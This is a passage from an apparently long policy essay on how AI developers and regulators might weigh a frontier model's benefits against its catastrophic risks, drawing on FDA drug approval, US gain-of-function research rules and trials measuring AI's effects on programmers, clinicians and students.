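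A company that counts only the attacks its model makes possible may even get the risk wrong. Suppose a release would lead to 10 additional break-ins at hospitals but allow defenders to prevent 30. A tester looking for dangerous abilities would record the 10, but hospitals would have 20 fewer break-ins overall. Someone who cares only about preventing harm should count the 30. They could still refuse to accept extra deaths in exchange for cheaper advertising, because prevented harm is easier to compare with caused harm than other benefits are.

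Timing weakens this argument. An attacker can exploit a new flaw the day he learns of it, but a hospital may take months to install the repair, so the 10 break-ins could happen well before most of the 30 that defenders prevent. Out of Control opposes mandatory approval but thinks it reasonable for cyber defenders to get powerful new models early, which would give them time to make repairs. Defenders have a harder task in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than fixing a browser, and the disease spreads in the meantime.

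### People who never agreed to the risk

A patient who takes a toxic cancer drug hopes to gain from it and has agreed to the danger. A farmer in a country where few people use AI models could die in a pandemic that a model helped to start, even though he never agreed to the risk and gets little benefit from the model. Saving many programmers a lot of time would not justify his death to his family.

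Yet governments regularly impose some risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Anyone who lives under a flight path could be hit by a falling aircraft, and no airline asks their permission. Most people accept this because the risk is tiny and because they or their neighbours also fly. The lack of consent is therefore a good reason to require much more benefit for the same risk than a patient would, and to give little weight to benefits that never reach the people in danger. A new vaccine would count for more than a company's profits, and the lack of consent doesn't seem to be a good reason to ignore the vaccine altogether.

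The US government took roughly this view of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a germ new properties. For example, they might alter a bird flu virus so that it spreads through the air between mammals. Such experiments can reveal which strains to watch, but an accident could start a pandemic. In October 2014 the government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS while it worked out a policy.

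*Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told agencies what to check before funding work on enhanced pandemic pathogens. The potential benefits to society had to justify the risks, there had to be no safer feasible method that would answer the same question equally well, and the laboratory had to show that it could respond quickly to accidents. The guidance also encouraged agencies to place the reviewers in an office that did not report to the head of the unit proposing to fund the work.

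When HHS, the federal health department, adopted its own version of these rules, it lifted the pause on its research. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* describes all four projects that the department reviewed. Two were studies of how bird flu spreads that had passed scientific review in 2013 before being paused. In 2018 the department's reviewers accepted both, with changes meant to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and both were funded in 2019. The reviewers rejected the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two projects, which they received in 2019 and 2024.

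Four cases are too few to prove much, but they are some evidence against the fear that officials who are allowed to consider benefits will approve everything. They also show that caution can delay research, since the two bird flu studies were held up for about five years.

### From weighing to a ban

In May 2024 the Biden administration merged this review with older rules on dual-use research and extended it to more kinds of work. Scientists and their institutions would have to identify risky projects and assess their benefits and risks, and federal departments would review the most dangerous ones. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days.

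The replacement, OSTP's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bars federal money for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Earlier reviewers had looked only at germs that might cause a pandemic, but this policy covers any germ that can cause disease.

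OSTP justifies the ban by asserting that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks, so its officials compared the two when they wrote the rule. In this respect the ban differs from the Delaney Clause, which it resembles at first sight. In a footnote, OSTP adds that some of the research will help to develop drugs and vaccines, and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. A scientist could reasonably read the footnote as an exception to the ban, or as a comment on how officials should define it.

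Projects that only might produce one of the outcomes can still get funding. The scientist and a university committee write a full assessment of benefits and risks, an independent federal body makes a recommendation within about 90 days, and the funding agency decides. The federal body's main task, though, is to make sure the work falls outside the ban.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules for high-risk pathogen research, thinks the new US policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, believes its purpose is to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research altogether. Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and they remain suspended. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden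 pandemic. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported fears that the ban would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

The two bans failed in opposite ways. The Delaney Clause is so precise that the FDA had to remove a dye it did not consider dangerous to people. Scientists cannot tell what the pathogen policy prohibits because its wording is vague, so officials will have to make the judgments that a ban was supposed to make unnecessary. A ban works best when it covers a narrow, clearly described class of things that are almost never worth the danger. Few people would object to a rule against recreating smallpox, for example. Models that are dangerous in cybersecurity are a much wider class, and some of those models are very useful.

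### Harm that nobody can undo

The FDA can approve a drug on incomplete evidence partly because it expects to learn from the first cases of harm and correct its mistake. After natalizumab caused its first brain infections, for example, the manufacturer took it off the market. Nobody could withdraw a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, or an engineered virus that had begun to spread, so if the first case of harm were a pandemic, it would be too late to correct the mistake.

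Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as Peter Marks argued about boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, who don't regain the muscle they lose. But a catastrophe would be a larger loss, and a company can't reverse it, whereas it can usually reverse its own decision to wait. That is a strong reason to give extreme harm extra weight, though decision theorists disagree about how much. It isn't a reason to ignore benefits. If a model would greatly improve the world's ability to detect new diseases, withholding it also leaves people exposed to an irreversible disaster.

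Drug reviewers know how to recognize and measure a harm such as liver damage, and a trial with thousands of patients lets them estimate how often it occurs. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can do this for frontier AI. They distinguish between not knowing how likely each possible harm is and not knowing all the possible harms. Testers search for dangers they have already imagined. Similarly, the stress tests that American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

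This is a serious objection to any precise sum of benefits and risks. It is a much weaker argument for a risk-only rule, because a company that releases a model after adding safeguards has also judged the remaining risk acceptable. If an estimate of the risk is too poor to compare with the benefits, it is also too poor to show that the risk is acceptable. A capability threshold avoids part of the problem, since testers can measure an ability without knowing how likely someone is to misuse it. But the company still has to estimate the risk when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

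On the other hand, Carpenter and Ezell also warn that a regulator should not choose the most restrictive option just because anyone can imagine a chain of events that ends the world.

### Benefits large enough to justify anything

A general-purpose model has so many different uses that their total value could outweigh almost any risk. Out of Control lists reading medical scans, flagging rare diseases, discovering drugs and detecting fraud, among others, and calls the number of safe uses infinite. Suppose a company estimates that a new model is worth $50 billion a year to the public and adds a one in 10,000 chance per year of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, far less than the benefit, so the release would pass a test that compares the two. It would still pass if the risk were 40 times as high.

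Comparing the whole model with no model wrongly leaves out a third option, which is to release the model with a filter that blocks detailed questions about dangerous viruses. If the filter costs legitimate users $100 million a year and removes nine-tenths of the risk, it saves $900 million in expected losses and is clearly worthwhile. The remaining $49.9 billion in benefits doesn't affect this choice, because the public gets it either way. Similarly, the FDA does not let a company use a drug's success in one disease to excuse its dangers in another, because each use needs its own evidence.

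This reply works only if the company can separate the dangerous uses from the rest. If it can't, the full $50 billion is at stake, and someone has to judge whether the estimate is honest, because sellers have a strong incentive to inflate it. A rule that considers only risks removes that incentive, but sellers would still be tempted to understate the risks.

Companies already weigh benefits in private when they choose a threshold or decide that a safeguard is too burdensome. Publishing the comparison would let outsiders criticize it, as Public Citizen did when it used the FDA's own documents to criticize the approval of Elevidys. But a published comparison might also make a bad decision look respectable. Which happens probably depends on whether the comparison's writer profits from its conclusion.

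### What drug approval takes for granted

If companies shouldn't be the only judges, an agency like the FDA is the obvious alternative. Carpenter and Ezell call its method approval regulation, in which the regulator requires tests and can use the results to keep a product off the market. Companies test thoroughly because they need the regulator's permission, and those that hope to sell more drugs later have good reason not to mislead the agency.

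The method also depends on conditions that the drug industry takes for granted. A regulator has to know what the product is. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a customer can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to tools that make it more dangerous. At some point the altered model should count as a new one, but nobody has established where that point is. A drug that fails its trials is also harmless in storage, while thieves could steal and use an unreleased model. A regulator might therefore have to approve a model's training as well as its sale.

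The regulator must also be able to see what companies do. Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and registration with the FDA, so it's hard to run one in secret. AI companies test their models on their own computers and often share little about the results. Supervision can require a large staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even the FDA struggles after a drug goes on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up research.

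Finally, the regulator has to catch people who ignore it. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners might notice. But developers keep finding methods that need less, and a company could move to a country with weaker rules. A dangerous drug mostly harms people in the country where it is sold, whereas a disease engineered with a model's help would spread to other countries, so governments need to coordinate much more over AI than over medicines.

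Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet. The two greatest obstacles, in their view, are enforcement and AI testers' lack of large samples and established warning signs of catastrophe. The second obstacle would affect anyone judging benefits and risks, including a company.

They do not think the idea is hopeless, because drug regulation also developed gradually. In 1906 Congress let the government inspect medicines and remove bad ones only after they were on sale. It required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as doctors and statisticians learned to run better trials. AI regulators could begin with registration and incident reports, use them to learn which tests predict harm, and add a veto later. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an early draft of the argument,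 suggests that governments may find AI rules easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which makes it easier to experiment.

Strict countries do not necessarily lose out to lax ones. European drug rules were once looser than American ones, and Europe moved towards the American standard. Carpenter and Ezell admit that, under a gradual approach, a severe enough disaster might happen before regulators have learned what they need to know.

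### Supporters and opponents of an FDA for AI

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed a licensing system on the principle that models should be "safe before sale". Carpenter's draft describes the system as explicitly based on the FDA. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, had earlier asked the US Congress for an FDA-like regime that would balance risks and benefits. The AI Now Institute, an American group critical of large technology companies, studied the FDA in 2024, with particular interest in how the power to block a sale makes companies produce information about their products that they would otherwise have little reason to collect.

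Supporters of applying the FDA's test to AI do not always notice how demanding it would be. The FDA looks for evidence of benefit as well as safety, so an AI agency that copied it would refuse a harmless chatbot with no demonstrated benefit, even though the chatbot would pass every capability threshold in use today.

Opponents have the opposite problem. Out of Control argues that any judgment of a model's safety must include the benefits that a delay would postpone, such as faster diagnoses and better-protected hospitals. But it rejects a system that would make companies prove those benefits. Without proof, the agency would have to rely on the companies' own claims.

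The post's argument about competition is better. Large companies can afford lawyers and withstand long delays, while start-ups and university laboratories can't, so a licensing system would favour the firms already in the lead. Carpenter and Ezell's analysis strengthens this argument, because they think approval works best in an industry with a few large firms that a regulator can watch. An agency could exempt small developers, but that would be safe only if they cannot build dangerous models, which becomes less certain every year as costs fall. The post also argues that requiring a licence for software that produces speech may violate the First Amendment. That objection would apply whether or not the agency counted benefits.

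### Washington's secret review

In 2026, the US government talked as if it might create an FDA for AI. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) linked the idea to Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from release because it was so good at finding security flaws. While officials were considering their options, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The FDA does not hold drugs to that standard, since it approves toxic cancer drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon distanced the president from the remark, promising that he would empower innovators rather than bureaucracy.

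In June Trump signed the much milder Executive Order 14409. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, to design a procedure for developers to give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the procedure is voluntary and that officials gain no power to approve or block a launch. Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to take part.

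The White House then decided to keep the procedure secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments should review such models but wants published thresholds and deadlines. She points out that under encryption export rules, companies have long known which key lengths need permission, even though the government's testing methods are classified. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* notes that nobody approves medicines by secret methods, but says the government probably has little to hide yet because the science is so immature. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system whose rules the public still had not seen.

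Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the officials consider benefits. The choice of a spy agency makes it likely that they focus on threats, because its staff know a lot about cyberattacks but have no particular reason to know how a model would help hospitals or schools. They may also see a benefit in a model's ability to attack other countries' computers, but few patients or programmers are looking for that kind of benefit.

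### Who should do the weighing

A company knows its model best, but it earns money only if it releases the model. An agency has no such incentive, but it may be too cautious, because people blame officials more for harmful approvals than for harmful delays. Out of Control calls the victims of delay an "invisible graveyard".

A drug might prevent 300 deaths a year and cause 10. If the FDA approves it, ten families can name the person they lost and the product responsible, and they can tell a journalist or a congressional committee. The 300 survivors do not know who they are, since many patients would have lived anyway. If the FDA waits a year, 300 people the drug would have saved die of a disease that has always killed people, and no doctor can identify them among everyone who died of it. An official who wanted to avoid blame would wait, even though waiting leads to 290 more deaths than approval.

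Patients who know they need a particular drug can counter this bias by making delay just as visible. In 1988 more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments for AIDS, and families of boys with Duchenne campaigned for Elevidys.

With AI, the bias could even reverse. If an agency delays a launch, the company knows what it has lost and can afford lobbyists. Most potential victims of an engineered pandemic don't know that a decision affecting them is being made. After an attack, investigators might never establish which model the attackers used, or whether they needed one. An official could therefore allow the release of a dangerous model with less fear of blame than an FDA official who approves a toxic drug.

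Outside evaluators are a third possibility. Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Trump and Biden White Houses on AI, have jointly asked Congress to require independent audits of developers' safety claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. De Mooy reports that a bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require such audits and security tests. Auditors could check a company's evidence about both benefits and risks if some of them understood medicine or education. They would have no more right than the company to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for the benefits. They might also hesitate to report unwelcome findings if the company chose and paid them.

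AI regulators could borrow the pathogen policy's division of work. The scientists who want to do the research make the case for it, because they know it best. A review body whose members have no conflict of interest examines the case, and a public official decides. OSTP also requires the review body to publish a yearly account of its recommendations, which is more than the White House has promised for AI.

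But that system's review is a condition of federal grants, so a scientist with a private sponsor can often avoid it. OSTP concedes that stopping the banned research nationwide would require a new law, which the law firm Jones Day (2026) still listed as unfinished in November. The largest AI companies do not need federal grants to build their models, so an agency would need legal power over them from the start. For now, officials improvise. In the weeks after the June order, De Mooy writes, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, without published criteria for what would justify such a step.

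## Measuring the good a model does

Someone has to measure a model's benefits before anyone can weigh them against its dangers. Drug companies have to measure a drug's benefits in trials, but AI companies don't have to do the same for a model. They test how a new model scores on exam questions and programming problems, but they release it without knowing how much better off its users will be.

### A claim narrow enough to test

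A claim about an AI model's benefits could be as narrow as a drug's indication, for example that the model helps clinicians in small clinics without a doctor treat more of their patients successfully. Researchers could test that claim and might find it false. A claim that a model benefits science, education and health care is too broad to test this way, because almost any result would be consistent with it.

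A general-purpose model is hard to judge by a narrow claim because people use it for many things and find more uses after its release. The problem arises even within one field. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics and concluded that the right main outcome for such a trial is still an open question. Counting recoveries from a single disease would have missed most of what the assistant does. Deaths and hospital stays matter for every disease, but they are so rare in ordinary clinics that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

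The benefit also depends on how people use the model. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly chose which of them could use AI. Students with AI scored higher on a test they took without it right afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. A company could honestly claim that its model helps students who ask it questions, but it also sells the model to students who want it to write their essays, and their gains may not last.

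A company could pick the few uses that probably account for most of a model's public value and make a separate claim about the benefit of each. The list would leave out many small benefits, but it would help the company see which safeguards would take away much of the model's value. If the main proven benefits were in teaching and software, a filter on detailed questions about viruses would barely reduce them.

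The claim should also state how the company will release the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists four benefits of these open-weight models: outsiders can examine them, academics and safety researchers can work on them, more people can adopt and adapt them, and power over AI spreads beyond a few companies and countries. A company that keeps the weights to itself can claim much less of most of these benefits, however good its model is.

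### Compared with what?

Suppose that clinicians working without AI make 1,000 treatment errors in every 10,000 visits, and that a company's new model would reduce this to 750. How many errors the model prevents depends on what the clinicians would have used otherwise:

| What clinicians would otherwise use | Errors per 10,000 visits | Errors the new model prevents |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 250 |
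| An open-weight model some months behind the frontier | 820 | 70 |
| The company's previous model | 800 | 50 |
| A rival's current model | 780 | 30 |

The company will want to advertise the 250 prevented errors. But in a clinic that already has the rival's model, the new model adds only 12% of that benefit, and less if the rival catches up. If such clinics handle a million visits a month and the rival releases an equally good model six months later, the company could claim 300,000 prevented errors in the first year, although its decision to release the model prevented only 18,000.

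The right comparator depends on the decision. A legislature considering a ban on all such models should compare them with no AI. A company deciding whether to release its next model should compare it with the best tool its users would otherwise have, which is often the company's previous model. That tool may differ between users. For a clinic that cannot afford any existing model, or whose language the existing models handle badly, the comparator is no AI, and a cheap new model could do a lot of good there even if it adds little elsewhere.

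Most consumers seem to have an alternative to their main AI assistant. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports that 85.7% of survey respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77.4% had used Google's Gemini, so at least 63% must have used both. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58.2% of respondents and Gemini for 25.4%. If either disappeared, many people would lose the tool they prefer but would still have another they already know.

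A model can also be compared with a person. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested Google's LearnLM model with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Pupils supported by LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. This is a demanding comparison because many pupils have no tutor at all. But the trial was small and exploratory, Google was testing its own model, and the result does not show whether a competitor's model would have done as well.

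A company should use the same comparator for risks and benefits, whichever one it chooses. If it argues that its model adds little danger because terrorists could use a rival's model instead, it has to accept that doctors could too. A company that compared its risks with those of rival models and its benefits with a world without AI could justify almost any release. Critics could cheat in the opposite direction by measuring the risk against the tools of 2021, as OpenAI's High threshold does, and the benefit against last month's best model.

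### Experiments with programmers

Programmers are the easiest users to study, since their work leaves detailed records. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 programmers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

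In a study by Becker and colleagues, programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and outside experts predicted savings of almost 40%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%. They knew their large, old projects better than the AI did, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers warned against applying the result to beginners, small new projects or later models.

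That August, METR tried to update the result with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI and the newcomers 4% less. Neither gain was statistically clear, because the plausible range for each group extended to 9% more time. METR considers these figures unreliable. In the new trial, 30% to 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The true gain was therefore probably larger than METR measured, though the size of the difference is unknown. A drug trial would have the same problem if the patients who expected to benefit most refused to risk getting the placebo.

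Other researchers have followed programmers at work without assigning AI at random. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check. The average rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these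 methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The extra code needed review, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review spread. The developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes than before, which is mildly reassuring. But He and colleagues could not tell how much the added code was worth.

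In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 programmers and matched each AI user with a similar programmer from a year earlier. The newest tools together raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%. But the number of projects programmers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of finished versions they released rose by 30%. More new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

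Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that people still do. If a feature takes four days to write and one day to review, a tool that writes it instantly cuts five days to one, and improving the tool further saves no more time. They express this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, where zero would mean that extra AI output is useless without extra human work. They could judge software quality only from ratings and downloads, and did not cover programs that companies write for internal use, where some of the missing benefit may be.

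### A trial with patients

The Kenyan trial is more like the ones the FDA demands. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, treat many of the country's patients. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of them, at 16 clinics, to work with or without a tool called AI Consult, which reads an officer's notes and raises an alert if something looks wrong. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged how many of the treatments had failed within 14 days. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, it was one of the first randomised trials to measure generative AI's effect on patients rather than on clinicians' performance.

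Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 whose officers didn't. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures to one more, so they could rule out a large benefit but not a small one. The tool cost about four cents per patient. Officers who had it also wrote better notes, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were about 70% higher.

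If a company cited the treatment plans as the benefit, the FDA would regard them as a surrogate endpoint, like the protein in the Elevidys trials, and would want to know how reliably better plans lead to healthier patients. In Kenya, the problem may have been the officers' response to the tool. When experts reviewed 1,000 of its most urgent alerts, they rated more than 90% of the advice as safe and appropriate, but the officers had followed it fully in only about a fifth of the cases.

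Individual stories give a more favourable picture. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, who credits the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. She may well be right, and the trial was too small to detect rare successes like this.

### A model nobody has used yet

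Good evidence about an AI model tends to come out after its maker has started selling a successor. The officers who saw the patients in Kenya used OpenAI's GPT-4o, WNYC reports. By the time the results came out in June 2026, OpenAI had released several newer models.

A company deciding whether to release its next model needs to know how much the model improves on earlier ones. He and colleagues tried to measure each new model's contribution at their software company, where three new Claude models came into use during the study. Output appeared to jump after the releases. But when they ran the same calculation for an invented release in August 2025, a month with no new model, they found an equally large jump. The developers were using AI more each month anyway, and the researchers could not separate the effect of this growing use from that of improvements in the models.

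Faster trials would help. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes one in which pupils preparing for British science exams either used an AI tutor called Medly or revised as they normally would. The researchers wanted an evaluation that schools could repeat as the technology changed. AI developers could run a similar trial before launching a model. They often give a few outside customers early access, and if they chose those customers by lottery from a longer list, they could compare them with the rest of the list, who would still have the previous model. A two-month trial would be too short to measure survival or exam grades, but long enough to measure errors in treatment plans or the time hospitals take to fix software flaws.

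The company could also rely partly on trials of an older model. If a trial had shown that the older model reduced treatment failures, and the new model gave better advice on the same kinds of cases, the new model would plausibly reduce them at least as much. This would be less plausible if the new model behaved differently, for instance by giving longer answers that busy clinicians didn't read. The company could run a trial of the new model after its release to settle the question, as drug companies must after an accelerated approval.

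### Who gains, and when

The average benefit of a model can be high even when most people gain very little. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked representative samples of American adults how much money they would want in return for giving up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50 but the median was only $11.40, because a minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the value.

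The people who use AI most are not always the ones who benefit. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers use AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet only the experienced programmers become more productive. Employers may also keep much of the gain from their workers' use of AI. The company that He and colleagues studied got more code, but its reviewers had twice as many pull requests to check.

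A model can benefit people who don't use it. The patients in Kenya didn't use AI Consult, but they would have been the main beneficiaries if it had worked well. Such benefits deserve more weight in a decision about third-party harm, since they can reach some of the people who bear the risk. By contrast, the benefits of a chatbot that drafts emails and could also help a terrorist go mostly to its users, while other people bear most of the harm. If a company sorted its claimed benefits by recipient, it would be easier to see how much of the good goes to its customers and how much to people who are exposed to the danger without using the product.

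Benefits can also take time to build up. According to an estimate by He and colleagues, developers' output was about 1.5 times its earlier level three months after they started using AI, and twice the earlier level after nine months. A criminal needs a working attack only once, so harm can come sooner. It is therefore wrong to compare a full year's benefit with the risks of the first few weeks, when the public has barely learned to use the model and nobody has yet found the holes in its safeguards.

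### Scores, sales and substitutes

Benchmark scores are the easiest thing to mistake for a benefit, because companies usually have them when they launch a model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and whether to seek help. Some participants could consult one of three AI models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. Participants who consulted the models named one less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than the participants without them.

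The models' knowledge often failed to reach the participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant at first left out important symptoms. The models suggested an average of about two conditions per conversation. Only a third of these suggestions were correct, and participants had trouble telling which ones. Neither medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. The three models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. A company that believes its new model is better could repeat the experiment to show it.

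Revenue is also a poor measure of public good because it can understate or overstate the benefit. Avinash Collis, one of the researchers behind the chatbot survey, estimates that AI tools were worth $97 billion to American users in 2024, on top of what they paid. The companies earned about $7 billion from them in the United States. If he is right, revenue left out about 93% of the total gain. Revenue overstates the benefit when a company wins a customer from a rival with a nearly identical product, because the company earns the full subscription price though the public gains almost nothing. A subscription used for fraud also adds as much revenue as one used for nursing.

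The survey figures are a better guide to public value, but a company would be wrong to claim them for one model. Respondents had to say whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot", according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, so their answers measure the value of having AI tools rather than none. Someone who would want $100 to go without any chatbot for a month might want only $5 to give up one brand, and nothing to give up last month's upgrade. To put a number on its own contribution, Anthropic would have to ask how much people would want to give up Claude while keeping other chatbots.

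### What voluntary use can prove

Defenders of the AI companies have a good reply to these doubts, which is that people know their own needs better than researchers do and use AI for thousands of small purposes that no trial will ever cover. By 2026, 115 million American adults were using chatbots, nearly all by choice. The programmers in METR's second study would rather leave tasks out of the study than do them without AI, even for $50 an hour. In a separate METR survey of 349 technical workers (2026), the typical respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month.

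Widespread use is evidence that people get something they value, but it may not be the benefit a company claims. The programmers in the first METR trial believed AI made them faster when it made them slower, though some benefited in another way because they found the work less tiring. In the survey, respondents typically thought AI let them work three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that AI leads people to take on tasks that have become easy but aren't very important, and that even the lower figures may be too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains.

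People's choices are more reliable evidence of a model's benefit when they can judge the result. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a letter can read it and see whether it is better. A person who asks about chest pain, or a student who hands over an essay, can't easily tell what would have happened without the chatbot. A company needs trials to measure the benefit of these uses, which are also among those it is most likely to mention when it argues that a model's benefits justify its dangers.

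Voluntary use can still put a rough upper limit on what a new model adds for consumers. *What is Generative AI Worth?* estimates that all chatbots together were worth $116 billion a year to American users in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026. About $20 billion of the increase came from 17 million additional users, and $36 billion came from a higher average value per user. That $36 billion reflects both new models from every developer and people's growing skill in using them, so any single model almost certainly added only a fraction of it. The estimate leaves out gains to employers, patients and people in other countries, which could be larger for some models.

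## Decision rules and worked numbers

A company with good estimates of a model's benefits and dangers still needs a rule for combining them. Two people who agree on every estimate could reach opposite decisions if they follow different rules.

### Four ways to decide

The simplest rule is a fixed ceiling on risk. The company sets a limit, such as one chance in 500,000 per year of a disaster, and releases the model only if the residual risk is no higher. The model's usefulness does not affect the decision. A capability threshold is a rough version of this rule that uses a level of ability instead of a probability.

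Under a net-benefit rule, the company releases the model if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. This means B > p × D, where B is the yearly benefit, p is the amount the model adds to the yearly probability of a disaster, and D is the damage the disaster would do. If the company could release the model with or without a safeguard, it picks the version with the larger expected net benefit. The FDA's test is similar but doesn't use this arithmetic.

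Under a combined rule, the company rejects any model whose risk is above a ceiling, however useful the model is. It also rejects a model below the ceiling if the model's expected harm exceeds its benefit.

The gross-disproportion rule comes from a British workplace safety law of 1974. Koessler and colleagues explain that operators may typically stop reducing risk only when the cost of a further safeguard is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. A company might therefore have to spend $3 million to prevent $1 million of expected harm, which it would not do under the net-benefit rule. Critics find the phrase vague and think it makes companies too cautious. The rule also doesn't specify when a company should give up on a product, which is why many industries apply it below a maximum level of risk.

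### How researchers put numbers on a drug

Doctors often describe a drug by its number needed to treat, which is how many patients they must treat for one more to benefit. Suppose 30% of patients on the invented epilepsy drug from the FDA's table stop having seizures, compared with 10% on placebo. The number needed to treat is one divided by the difference, or 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5. The number needed to harm works the same way. Three of the 1,500 patients had bone marrow failure, so if none of them would have had it without the drug, the number needed to harm is 500. Treating 500 patients would therefore stop seizures in 100 more of them than placebo would, and cause one case of bone marrow failure. The drug is worth giving if one case of bone marrow failure is less bad than 100 people continuing to have seizures.

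A number needed to treat is easy to understand, but the estimate behind it can be very uncertain. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the best estimate is that clinics would need to use the tool for 200 patients to prevent one treatment failure. The plausible range runs from preventing one failure for every 77 patients to causing one for every 1,000.

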